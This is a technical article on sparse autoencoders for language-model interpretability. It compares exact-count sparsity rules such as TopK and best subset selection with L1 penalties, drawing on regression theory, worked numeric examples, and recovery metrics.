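# Does exact-count sparsity recover truer internal features than L1 penalties?

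## What is compared and what "true feature" means

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one to break those signals into parts that a person can interpret. Like older methods in sparse coding and dictionary learning, it rebuilds each signal from a few items in a large set, and it needs a rule to keep the number of items small. An exact-count rule fixes that number, while an L1 penalty lets it vary and penalizes the combined strength of the items used. Statisticians have compared the same two strategies in regression for decades, under the names best subset selection and the lasso, so regression is a natural place to look for evidence on which one picks the right items. How much of that evidence carries over depends on what a sparse autoencoder shares with a regression, and on what "right" can mean when nobody has a list of the correct items.

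### Activations, superposition and dictionaries

When a neural network processes an input, each layer holds a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each position in the input. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, this vector has 768 entries. Single entries seldom mean anything on their own, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept ("is written in French", "mentions a dog") applies to the input.

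A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts. Superposition is the idea that the network fits the extra concepts in by letting their directions overlap. The smallest case in the survey by Shi and colleagues has two features, each either on (1) or off (0), which share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are on. If the features are independent and each is on with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, and the decoder explains a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance, however rare the features are.

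If three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, any one of them can be recovered exactly when it is active alone. When all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no active features. Recovery under superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the standard form in two steps. An encoder turns the activation $x$, with $d$ entries, into a longer vector $z$ with $m$ entries, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

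$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that sets many entries to zero. The vector $z$ is the code, and each of its coordinates is a latent. The columns of $W_{dec}$, scaled to unit length, are the atoms that make up the dictionary. The atoms with nonzero coefficients for a given input form the support. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ plus, in some versions, a sparsity penalty $\lambda S(z)$. In an L1 autoencoder, $S$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A TopK autoencoder needs no penalty, because its $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

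### Why the count is hard and the penalty is easy

The L0 of a code is its number of nonzero coefficients. With a fixed dictionary $W$, one would ideally find the code $z$ for each activation $x$ that minimises $\|x - Wz\|_2^2$ subject to an L0 of at most $k$. For a dictionary of 3,072 atoms and $k = 60$, there are about $10^{127}$ ways to choose which 60 coefficients are nonzero, which is too many to try.

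A fast method that works for every dictionary is also very unlikely to exist. Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, proved that finding the fit with the fewest nonzero entries is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of deciding whether some of the three-element subsets in a given collection cover every element of a set exactly once. Write each subset as a column with three ones, and take a column of all ones as the target. For a set of $n$ elements, any good fit needs at least $n/3$ columns, and $n/3$ are enough only if an exact cover exists, so finding the sparsest fit also solves the cover problem. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of $\ell_{0}$ minimization problems*, extended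 the analysis to nonnegative coefficients, which most sparse autoencoders use. *Variable Selection is Hard* (2014) proves that the problem is hard in the worst case even for algorithms that are allowed some slack on both the number of variables and the accuracy of the fit.

The L1 penalty avoids the difficulty by replacing the count of nonzero coefficients with the sum of their absolute values, which is convex. The count is not convex, because the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have one nonzero entry while the point halfway between them has two. The sum of absolute values is 1 at all three points. This sum is the largest convex function that never exceeds the count when coefficients lie between −1 and 1, and in this sense L1 is a convex relaxation of L0. In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard algorithms solve the problem in polynomial time. But L1 penalizes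 the size of coefficients as well as their number, so its solution can differ from the sparsest one. *A Risk Ratio Comparison of $l_0$ and $l_1$ Penalized Regression* (2015) points out that the less sparse solution can have the smaller L1 norm.

A TopK autoencoder takes the $k$ largest outputs of its encoder in a single pass, without searching over supports, so it satisfies the count constraint but may not find the best support of that size, as best subset selection does. Similarly, an L1 autoencoder does not solve the lasso for each input. Theorems about best subset selection or the lasso describe exact solutions, so they apply to an autoencoder only as far as its encoder comes close to those solutions.

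### The regression inside the autoencoder

The link to regression becomes visible once the encoder is out of the way. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced it with a separate optimisation for each activation:

$$\min_{a \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_{dec}\,a - b_{dec}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1.$$

This is a lasso with nonnegative coefficients. In the textbook setting, which the lecture notes *Statistical Estimation* (2014) illustrate with a firm that predicts its customers' incomes, every row of the data is a customer, every column is a recorded attribute, and only a few attributes matter. The autoencoder's version has the same algebra and a rather strange reading:

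| In regression | In a sparse autoencoder | Size in the simulations of Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Design matrix | Decoder matrix | 768 rows; 3,072 to 12,288 columns |
| Response | One activation, less the decoder's bias | One vector |
| Sample size | Activation dimension $d$ | 768 |
| Number of variables | Dictionary size $m$ | 3,072 to 12,288 |
| Coefficients | The code for that activation | One per atom |
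| True sparsity | Number $k$ of features truly active | 60 on average |
| Noise | The part of the activation that the true features do not explain | None |
| Correlation between variables | Coherence, the similarity between atoms | Low, since the directions are random |

The coordinates of a single activation now take the place of the customers. The network's architecture fixes their number, so more text does not increase it. A million more activations give a million more regressions, each with the same design matrix and 768 observations. Theorems that assume the sample size grows while everything else stays fixed are therefore of little use here. The relevant theorems allow many more variables than observations, and the table has between 4 and 16 times as many.

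Recovery is still guaranteed in that regime by compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, if the design matrix is suitably random and $d$ exceeds a constant times $k\log(m/k)$. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, where nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical hidden layer in a language model has 4,096. The figure of 920 comes from setting the formula's unknown constant to 1, so it is better read as a rough scale than as a guarantee.

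### Three tasks

Regression theory is about finding the support when the dictionary is known. The method is given the correct atoms and one activation, and it must identify which atoms went into that activation.

In practice the atoms are unknown, so dictionary learning has to estimate them from many activations whose codes are also unknown. In regression terms, this means estimating the design matrix from the responses alone. An autoencoder must also learn an encoder that predicts each code in one pass instead of solving for it. This is called amortised inference, because the optimisation happens during training and computing each code afterwards takes little work. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) ran separate experiments with known codes, with a known dictionary and with neither.

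They also proved that an encoder made of one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity cannot return the right code for every sparse input, even where an ideal solver could. The linear map takes only $d$ numbers as input, so its outputs span at most $d$ dimensions, whereas the true codes lie in many different subspaces of a larger space. *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017), however, proves that a single layer of this type finds the correct support with high probability if its weights are already close to the true atoms and those atoms overlap little. The two results are compatible because the first concerns exact codes for all sparse inputs, while the second concerns only the support for typical ones.

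Two studies have tested how much each task contributes to failure. Choi and colleagues froze the dictionaries of trained autoencoders and then solved for each input's coefficients again. With 3,072 atoms, all equally common, both dictionaries were nearly perfect, yet re-solving raised the correlation with the true coefficients from 0.833 to 0.975 for the L1 autoencoder and from 0.862 to 0.947 for TopK. So under both sparsity rules, the encoder had lost recoverable information about the coefficients. With 12,288 atoms, the TopK dictionary was bad, and re-solving left the correlation at 0.023. Barin-Pacela and colleagues had found the same pattern. In their experiments, a per-input solver did almost perfectly with the true dictionary but could not compensate for a dictionary that an autoencoder had learned. They concluded that dictionary learning is the bottleneck.

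That seems true of finished autoencoders, but the tasks are interdependent during training because each update to the atoms relies on the codes the encoder supplies. Choi and colleagues solved for the codes throughout training, re-estimated the chosen coefficients without the penalty, and discouraged near-duplicate atoms. They recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings. In earlier experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, solving for each input's codes without those additions had worked less well at larger sizes. A regression theorem that favours either exact counts or L1 therefore bears directly on only one step, and recovery may fail at a different one.

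### Three meanings of "true"

A feature can be true in the sense that an experimenter planted it. The experimenter chooses some directions, mixes them sparsely to make artificial activations, and checks whether the method recovers them. This is the only case in which the true features are known. The linear representation hypothesis also holds by construction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, meaning a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a real language model. Success is weaker evidence, because real features may be correlated, nested or curved in ways that the experimenter left out.

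Real networks have no known set of correct features to check against, so researchers often ask whether a feature is reproducible. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign. They treat this as a precondition for recovering any ground truth. If there is a single correct dictionary, which some researchers doubt, two runs that disagree cannot both have found it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a method with a consistent bias will return the same wrong atoms every time. Choi and colleagues found that agreement between runs closely tracked recovery of planted features, with correlations of 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for coefficients. But their data points span easy and hard settings, and a hard setting lowers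 both scores, so the correlations are weaker evidence that higher agreement indicates the better of two methods on the same data.

In the most demanding sense, which is causal, a feature is true if the network uses it and changing it changes the output in the expected way. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) showed that a close geometric match can fail this test. In a toy model with 22 well-represented planted features, every feature had a matching atom with a cosine of at least 0.90. But in a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matched atoms never fired when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a degraded autoencoder, 17 never fired when their feature was present, and some of these had cosines of almost exactly 1. This happens partly because the usual score ignores sign. One atom can match two features that point in opposite directions, but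 an encoder that passes only positive values will activate it for just one of them.

### Measures of recovery

The simplest score finds the atom with the largest absolute cosine to each true feature, then either averages these values or counts how many pass a threshold such as Bal's 0.90. Some similarity is expected by chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, and the average feature had a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, so a best match of 0.15 is not evidence that the feature was recovered.

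Several features can have the same best-matching atom, which inflates the score of a dictionary that has merged them. One-to-one matching prevents this by pairing features with atoms to maximize total similarity, using each atom at most once. Papers use different names for the resulting average. Choi and colleagues call it decoder cosine similarity and reserve "MCC" for the correlation between matched coefficients across inputs, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use "MCC" for the cosine between matched atoms. A reported MCC can therefore describe either the codes or the dictionary, depending on the paper.

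Precision and recall apply to the support. Precision is the share of active latents whose matched feature is present, and recall is the share of present features whose latent is active. One can compute them within each input, or for each latent across inputs, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do. Within a single input, L0 limits both regardless of the method. For example, a code with 90 active latents on an input with 60 true features cannot have a precision above two thirds. If the code's L0 equals the true $k$, precision and recall are equal, because both divide the number of correct picks by $k$. Comparing an exact-count rule with an L1 penalty at different values of L0 therefore confuses the effect of the rule with the effect of the count.

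Explained variance measures reconstruction, as 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the activations. Papers on real models often report it because it can be computed without knowing the true features. It is a poor guide to the other scores. In the simulations of Choi and colleagues, an L1 autoencoder whose atoms matched the planted ones at 0.983 explained 66% of the variance, while a TopK autoencoder whose atoms scored 0.181, little better than chance, still explained 40%. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a variant of TopK that spreads its count over a batch of inputs explained 80% of the variance on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, but its average best-match cosine was 0.32.

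## How each sparsity rule selects and shrinks coefficients

With a fixed dictionary $W$, most sparse regression methods choose the code $z$ for an activation $x$ by minimizing

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Wz\|_2^2 + \sum_j p(|z_j|),$$

where $p$ is the penalty on a single coefficient. The lasso sets $p(t) = \lambda t$. Best subset selection has no penalty and instead allows at most $k$ nonzero coefficients. A close relative, the L0 penalty, adds a flat $\lambda$ for each nonzero coefficient, however large it is.

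These rules are easiest to compare on an orthonormal dictionary, whose atoms have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. Each atom then has a raw coefficient $r_j = w_j^\top x$, the value that plain least squares would give it. The minimization splits into a separate problem for each atom, finding the $z$ that minimizes $\tfrac{1}{2}(z - r)^2 + p(|z|)$. The atoms of a real sparse autoencoder overlap, but the orthonormal case isolates the effect of the penalty from the effect of that overlap.

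### Soft and hard thresholds

For the lasso, the solution for one coefficient is the soft threshold:

$$S(r, \lambda) = \operatorname{sign}(r)\,\max(|r| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

The L1 penalty sets raw coefficients no larger than $\lambda$ to zero and moves every larger one toward zero by $\lambda$. This movement, called shrinkage, happens even when a perfect fit is available, because the squared error is almost flat near the raw coefficient $r$ while the penalty keeps falling at the rate $\lambda$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an autoencoder with one feature of true size 1 and $\lambda = 1$ minimizes $(1 - f)^2 + f$, so it reconstructs 1/2. The coefficient loses only half of $\lambda$ because this loss leaves out the factor of ½. Papers differ on this convention, so their values of $\lambda$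 are not directly comparable.

Best subset selection keeps the $k$ largest raw coefficients. The L0 penalty keeps a coefficient only if the error it removes, $r^2/2$, exceeds $\lambda$, which means $|r| > \sqrt{2\lambda}$. Both are hard thresholds, since they either leave a coefficient unchanged or set it to zero.

Shrinkage has a drawback, but it also makes the fit more stable. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, point out that the lasso's fit changes continuously with the data, while the fit of best subset selection jumps. Suppose two atoms have raw coefficients of 1.20 and 1.19, and the count limit leaves room for only one. A change of 0.02 in the data can swap them, and one coefficient falls from 1.2 to zero. Under the lasso, the same change moves a coefficient by at most 0.02.

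### Penalties between the count and L1

In 2001 Fan and Li proposed a penalty called SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), which treats small coefficients as the lasso does and stops charging extra for large ones. Zhang (2010), in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*, proposed the MCP along the same lines. With a shape parameter $\gamma$, the two penalties are

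$$p_{\text{MCP}}(t) = \begin{cases} \lambda t - \dfrac{t^2}{2\gamma} & t \le \gamma\lambda \\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma\lambda^2}{2} & t > \gamma\lambda \end{cases} \qquad p_{\text{SCAD}}(t) = \begin{cases} \lambda t & t \le \lambda \\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma\lambda t - (t^2 + \lambda^2)/2}{\gamma - 1} & \lambda < t \le \gamma\lambda \\[4pt] \dfrac{(\gamma + 1)\lambda^2}{2} & t > \gamma\lambda. \end{cases}$$

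The MCP and SCAD penalties both start with slope $\lambda$ and become flat beyond $\gamma\lambda$. The MCP's slope falls from the start, while SCAD keeps the full slope up to $\lambda$. *Coordinate descent algorithms for nonconvex penalized regression* (Breheny and Huang, 2011) gives the solutions for one coefficient, where $r$ is the raw value and $S(r, \lambda)$ is $r$ soft-thresholded by $\lambda$. The MCP solution is $S(r, \lambda)/(1 - 1/\gamma)$ when $|r| \le \gamma\lambda$ and $r$ otherwise. It approaches the lasso as $\gamma$ grows and a hard threshold at $\lambda$ as $\gamma$ falls toward 1. The SCAD solution is $S(r, \lambda)$ up to $|r| = 2\lambda$, then $S(r, \frac{\gamma\lambda}{\gamma - 1})/(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma - 1})$ up to $\gamma\lambda$, and $r$ after that.

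Because these penalties are not convex, a solver can get stuck in a local minimum. Zhang designed the MCP to be as close to convex as possible, given its initial slope and the point where it becomes flat. Breheny and Huang note that the whole MCP objective is convex if $\gamma$ exceeds $1/c$, where $c$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of similarities between variables. In a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions, $c$ is zero, so no finite $\gamma$ is large enough. Zhang's theory avoids this problem by requiring convexity only on small sets of atoms.

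Three other methods keep the problem convex:

- **Adaptive lasso** (Zou, 2006): The penalty is $\lambda w_j t$, with a separate weight for each atom. The weight is typically 1 divided by the size of an initial estimate, so atoms that already look large receive little shrinkage. The method therefore needs a reasonable first estimate.
- **Relaxed lasso** (Meinshausen, 2007): In the simplified version that Hastie and colleagues use, the code is $\phi\,\hat z_{\text{lasso}} + (1 - \phi)\,\hat z_{\text{LS}}$, where $\hat z_{\text{LS}}$ is the least-squares fit on the atoms the lasso selected. Setting $\phi = 0$ gives full refitting.
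- **Elastic net**: The penalty is $\lambda_1 t + \lambda_2 t^2$, and the solution for one coefficient is $S(r, \lambda_1)/(1 + 2\lambda_2)$. This shrinks more than the lasso, in exchange for a more stable solution when atoms are similar.

Refitting corrects the coefficients' magnitudes but doesn't change which ones are selected. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) points out that the relaxed lasso uses the lasso's support, so it keeps the lasso's selection errors.

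### One example, eight rules

Take three perpendicular atoms with raw coefficients 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4, and set $\lambda = 1$ in the half-squared-error form.

| Rule | Setting | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | $\lambda = 1$ | 2.0, 0.2, 0 |
| Elastic net | $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ | 1.0, 0.1, 0 |
| SCAD | $\gamma = 3.7$ | 2.59, 0.2, 0 |
| MCP | $\gamma = 3$ | 3.0, 0.3, 0 |
| Adaptive lasso | weights 1/raw coefficient | 2.67, 0.37, 0 |
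| Refitted lasso | $\phi = 0$ | 3.0, 1.2, 0 |
| Best subset | $k = 2$ | 3.0, 1.2, 0 |
| L0 penalty | $\lambda = 1$ | 3.0, 0, 0 |

The middle coefficient varies most between rules in relative terms. The MCP restores the large coefficient to its full raw value but leaves the middle one at a quarter of its raw value, because it shrinks larger coefficients less. The L0 penalty drops the middle atom, because keeping it would reduce the error by only 0.72 but add a penalty of 1.

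All eight rules rank the atoms in the same order, because a larger raw coefficient never gives a smaller result. If we tune them all to keep two atoms, they keep the same two. So when atoms are uncorrelated, the rules differ only in their cutoffs and the magnitudes they assign.

The cut-off still matters when there are many inputs. Suppose a second activation has raw coefficients 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The lasso with $\lambda = 1$ sets all three to zero, while best subset selection with $k = 2$ again keeps two atoms. Which method is better depends on whether the number of true features varies between inputs.

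Separate weights or thresholds for each atom can also change the order. If the adaptive lasso took its weights from other data and gave the middle atom a weight of 1.5 and the small one 0.3, it would drop the middle atom's coefficient of 1.2 and shrink the small atom's from 0.4 to 0.1. Without such separate settings, two rules can rank atoms differently only if the atoms are correlated. Each atom's raw coefficient then includes a contribution from every other active atom that overlaps with that atom, and rules that correct for this differently can choose different supports.

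Correlation between atoms also changes the amount of shrinkage. Hastie and colleagues give the lasso's solution on its active atoms as the least-squares solution minus $\lambda (W_A^\top W_A)^{-1} s$, where $W_A$ contains the active atoms and $s$ the signs of their coefficients. When two active atoms have positive coefficients, each coefficient shrinks by $2\lambda/3$ if the cosine between the atoms is 0.5, and by $2\lambda$ if it is −0.5.

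More importantly, shrinkage can cause selection errors. The shrunken coefficients leave part of the activation in the residual, and a wrong atom that resembles a correct one can reduce the error by fitting some of that part. Zhang argues that this bias "severely interferes with variable selection" when there are many variables and many of them truly matter.

### From regression rules to encoders

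An autoencoder doesn't solve any of these problems exactly. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that its encoder resembles the first iteration of a standard solver, the proximal gradient method. Each iteration takes a step that reduces the squared error, then applies a threshold that makes the code sparser. Starting from a code of all zeros, the first iteration computes $W^\top(x - b)$ and applies the threshold to it. An encoder has the same form, but training sets its matrix and bias separately from the dictionary.

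Write $u = W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}$ for the encoder's outputs before the threshold. The main designs are then:

| Autoencoder | Coefficient of latent $i$ | Sparsity term in training | Closest regression rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | $\max(u_i, 0)$ | $\lambda \sum_i z_i$ | Lasso |
| Gated | $\max(u_i, 0)$ if a separate gate $g_i > 0$, else 0 | $\lambda \sum_i \max(g_i, 0)$ | Relaxed lasso, loosely |
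| JumpReLU | $u_i$ if $u_i > \theta_i$, else 0 | $\lambda$ times L0 | L0 penalty |
| TopK | $u_i$ if among the $k$ largest for the input, else 0 | None | Best subset, loosely |
| BatchTopK | $u_i$ if among the $nk$ largest in a batch of $n$ inputs, else 0 | None | Best subset with an average count |
| Matching pursuit | Built up one atom at a time | None | Forward stepwise selection |

**ReLU with L1.** ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. But training under the L1 penalty can lower the encoder's bias, which has the same effect as the subtracted $\lambda$. This removes weak false activations but also makes the true ones too small. Halving a latent's coefficient and doubling the length of its decoder column would also halve its penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training has to fix the columns at unit length or multiply each coefficient in the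 penalty by the length of its column.

**Gated.** Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues argued that the encoder both detects which features are present and estimates their size, and that the L1 penalty is useful only for detection. In their encoder, a gate, $g = W_{gate}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{gate}$, determines whether a latent is active, and $u$ sets its size. The on/off gate passes no gradient, so they apply the penalty to the positive part of $g$. They also add a second reconstruction loss, in which a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the activation from those same values. Only this loss trains the gate to keep useful latents on. The two encoder matrices share their directions, which makes the gated encoder mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder.

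**JumpReLU.** *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) replaces the L1 penalty with a penalty on the number of active latents. On any one input, a small change in the threshold $\theta_i$ usually turns no latent on or off, so the gradient of the count is zero. But the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly with the threshold, because some inputs always have $u_i$ close to it. The method estimates this slope from the inputs whose $u_i$ falls in a narrow window around $\theta_i$. If the latent's borderline activations reduce the reconstruction error by less than $\lambda$, the threshold rises; otherwise it falls. The penalty contributes no gradient to the other weights, so they are trained only to reduce reconstruction error.

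**BatchTopK.** In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) fixed the total number of active latents in each batch, so an input with more features can use more latents. In one of their models, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. After training, they replaced the batch rule with one fixed threshold for all latents, which they set by averaging the smallest positive coefficient from each batch. Like the lasso, the finished autoencoder zeroes coefficients below a cut-off, but like best subset selection, it doesn't shrink the ones it keeps. The number of latents per input is exact only as a batch average during training.

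*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability* brings the adaptive lasso and the elastic net into the same framework. In this paper, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i |z_i| + \lambda_2 \|z\|_2^2.$$

Computing a separate first estimate for every input would take too much computation, so $w_i$ is based on a running average of each latent's activity. These weights are shared across inputs, so they can change the ranking within an input, as in the example with weights of 1.5 and 0.3.

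### TopK is not best subset selection

Best subset selection compares the fit of different sets of atoms, while TopK takes the $k$ largest encoder outputs. The two give the same answer on an orthonormal dictionary with an encoder that only applies $W^\top$, but they can disagree when atoms are correlated.

In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) compared TopK with a solver called iterative thresholding with inversion. The solver picks the $k$ largest entries of $W^\top x$, refits those coefficients by least squares, uses the remaining error to revise its choice, and repeats. TopK performs only the first selection, which they proved is enough to find the correct entries when the atoms overlap little and the true coefficients are not too unequal. Because TopK skips the refit, its coefficients can be wrong even though no penalty shrinks them. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*,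 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept each input's active latents and re-estimated only their coefficients, which improved reconstruction for both TopK and L1 autoencoders.

Matching pursuit corrects for overlap between atoms by selecting them one at a time. In the version Costa, Fel and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the residual starts as the activation minus a bias. Each step finds the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, uses that inner product as its coefficient, and subtracts the atom's contribution. A near-duplicate of the chosen atom then has a small inner product with the residual, whereas TopK might have selected both atoms. After $T$ steps the code has at most $T$ active atoms, and fewer if the method chooses the same one more than once. The method doesn't search over sets of atoms, and an early mistake can affect every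 later step. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper, describes the algorithm as greedy and not globally optimal.

A better solver may not describe the network more accurately, though. According to Shi and colleagues, some researchers defend the one-pass encoder by arguing that a network probably can't use information that only an iterative solver can extract. Nobody seems to have tested this argument directly.

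### Which latents receive a gradient

Training changes a latent only through the inputs on which it receives a gradient. In an L1 autoencoder, an active latent receives one gradient from the reconstruction error and another from the penalty, which pushes its coefficient toward zero with the same strength whatever the coefficient's size. If the pre-activation $u_i$ is negative, ReLU passes no gradient to the latent's encoder weights. Its decoder column doesn't change either, because that column's gradient is the reconstruction error multiplied by the latent's coefficient, which is zero. A latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input is therefore dead, and the basic loss can't revive it.

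TopK removes the constant pull toward zero but makes it harder for a latent to be active, because its output must be among the $k$ largest as well as positive. With 32,768 latents and $k = 32$, about 0.1% of them receive a gradient from any one input. Makhzani and Frey described a problem early in training, where some latents happen to fit groups of inputs slightly better, training improves those latents further, and the rest are never chosen. They avoided the problem on images of handwritten digits by starting with $k = 100$ and lowering it to 15 over the first half of training.

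In language models, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents with the largest outputs to reconstruct the remaining error. With both changes, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead. L1 doesn't prevent dead latents either. Gao and colleagues cite a ReLU autoencoder from Anthropic in which only about 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

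Similarity between atoms probably makes this worse for TopK, because the same few latents can keep ranking highest. In synthetic data where all atoms shared a large common component, Chaudhry and colleagues found that TopK lost over 95% of its dictionary, compared with about 41% for their adaptive elastic net. But they trained every model without an auxiliary loss, so the comparison is weak evidence about TopK as people normally use it.

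### Why researchers moved from L1 to counts

L1 was not always the default penalty for sparse autoencoders. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) notes that few sparse autoencoder papers used it, although it was common in sparse coding. Other papers penalized each unit's bias or average output.

Makhzani and Frey introduced the TopK rule in 2013. They wanted to study sparsity by itself. Earlier methods combined it with special activation functions, random sampling and penalties, and some didn't guarantee a sparse code for each input. They also wanted a fast encoder, and theirs needs only a matrix multiplication and a sort. They judged the method mainly by how well its codes worked for classifying images.

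The influential early papers that applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023 used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI returned to TopK the following year and gave four reasons. TopK removes the L1 penalty and the shrinkage it causes. It lets researchers set L0 directly instead of searching for the right $\lambda$, which makes models easier to compare. It reconstructed activations better at the same L0, and the margin grew with autoencoder size. It also sets weak activations to zero, which made randomly chosen examples that activate a latent more consistent in meaning.

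These are good practical reasons, but only the last concerns what a latent represents, and none shows that TopK finds truer atoms. Shrinkage also explains only part of TopK's better reconstruction, since refitting the coefficients closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. Gao and colleagues called using exactly $k$ latents for every token "likely suboptimal" and would have preferred to constrain the average number, which BatchTopK did later that year.

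## Theorems on recovering the right atoms from a known dictionary

An exact count and an L1 penalty can rank atoms differently only when the atoms overlap, meaning they are not perpendicular. Statisticians and signal-processing researchers have worked out fairly precisely how much overlap each method can work under. Their theorems assume a known dictionary $W$ and an activation $x = Wz^*$ plus noise, where the true code $z^*$ has $k$ nonzero coefficients. A method succeeds if it returns the true support $S$, the set of atoms whose coefficients in $z^*$ are nonzero.

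### An example with three atoms

Take three atoms of length 1 in three dimensions:

$$d_1 = (1, 0, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1, 0), \qquad d_3 = (0.6,\ 0.6,\ 0.529).$$

The activation is $x = d_1 + d_2 = (1, 1, 0)$ with no noise, so the true code is $(1, 1, 0)$. The atom $d_3$ has a cosine of 0.6 with each of the other two, so its inner product with $x$ is 1.2. The inner products of $d_1$ and $d_2$ with $x$ are both 1, so the wrong atom matches the activation better than either correct one.

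The lasso does not recover the right support at any value of $\lambda$. By symmetry, it gives $d_1$ and $d_2$ the same coefficient $a$, and it gives $d_3$ some coefficient $c$. At the solution, every active atom has an inner product of exactly $\lambda$ with the residual, so $a = 1 - 1.43\lambda$ and $c = 0.71\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the code is $(0.857, 0.857, 0.071)$. A smaller penalty shrinks the coefficient of $d_3$ but never makes it zero. With a larger penalty, $a$ reaches zero at $\lambda = 0.7$, and from there up to $\lambda = 1.2$ the lasso uses $d_3$ alone. Above 1.2 the code is empty.

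Best subset selection with $k = 2$ compares pairs of atoms. It picks the right pair, $d_1, d_2$, because that pair fits exactly, while $d_1, d_3$ leaves a squared error of 0.4375. But with $k = 1$ it picks $d_3$, because $d_3$ leaves a squared error of 0.56, compared with 1 for either $d_1$ or $d_2$.

| Method | Code for $d_1, d_2, d_3$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.857, 0.857, 0.071 | 0.02 |
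| Lasso, $\lambda = 0.8$ | 0, 0, 0.4 | 1.20 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 0.1$, refitted | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 0.8$, refitted | 0, 0, 1.2 | 0.56 |
| Best subset, $k = 2$ | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Best subset, $k = 1$ | 0, 0, 1.2 | 0.56 |
| TopK, tied weights, $k = 2$ | 1, 0, 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 0.28, 0, 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Matching pursuit with refitting, two steps | 0.44, 0, 0.94 | 0.44 |

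The TopK row assumes tied weights, so the encoder matrix is the transpose of the dictionary. The encoder outputs are then 1, 1 and 1.2, and TopK keeps $d_3$ and one of the other two atoms (the table breaks the tie in favour of $d_1$). Matching pursuit also starts with $d_3$. Both methods select the correct number of atoms but get the support wrong, since neither compares pairs of atoms.

An L1 autoencoder with tied weights and equal biases would do no better, because it thresholds the same three outputs. An encoder with free weights could get this example right by using the inverse of the dictionary, which maps $x$ to 1, 1, 0. That inverse exists only because there are as many dimensions as atoms, so this approach would fail for a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions.

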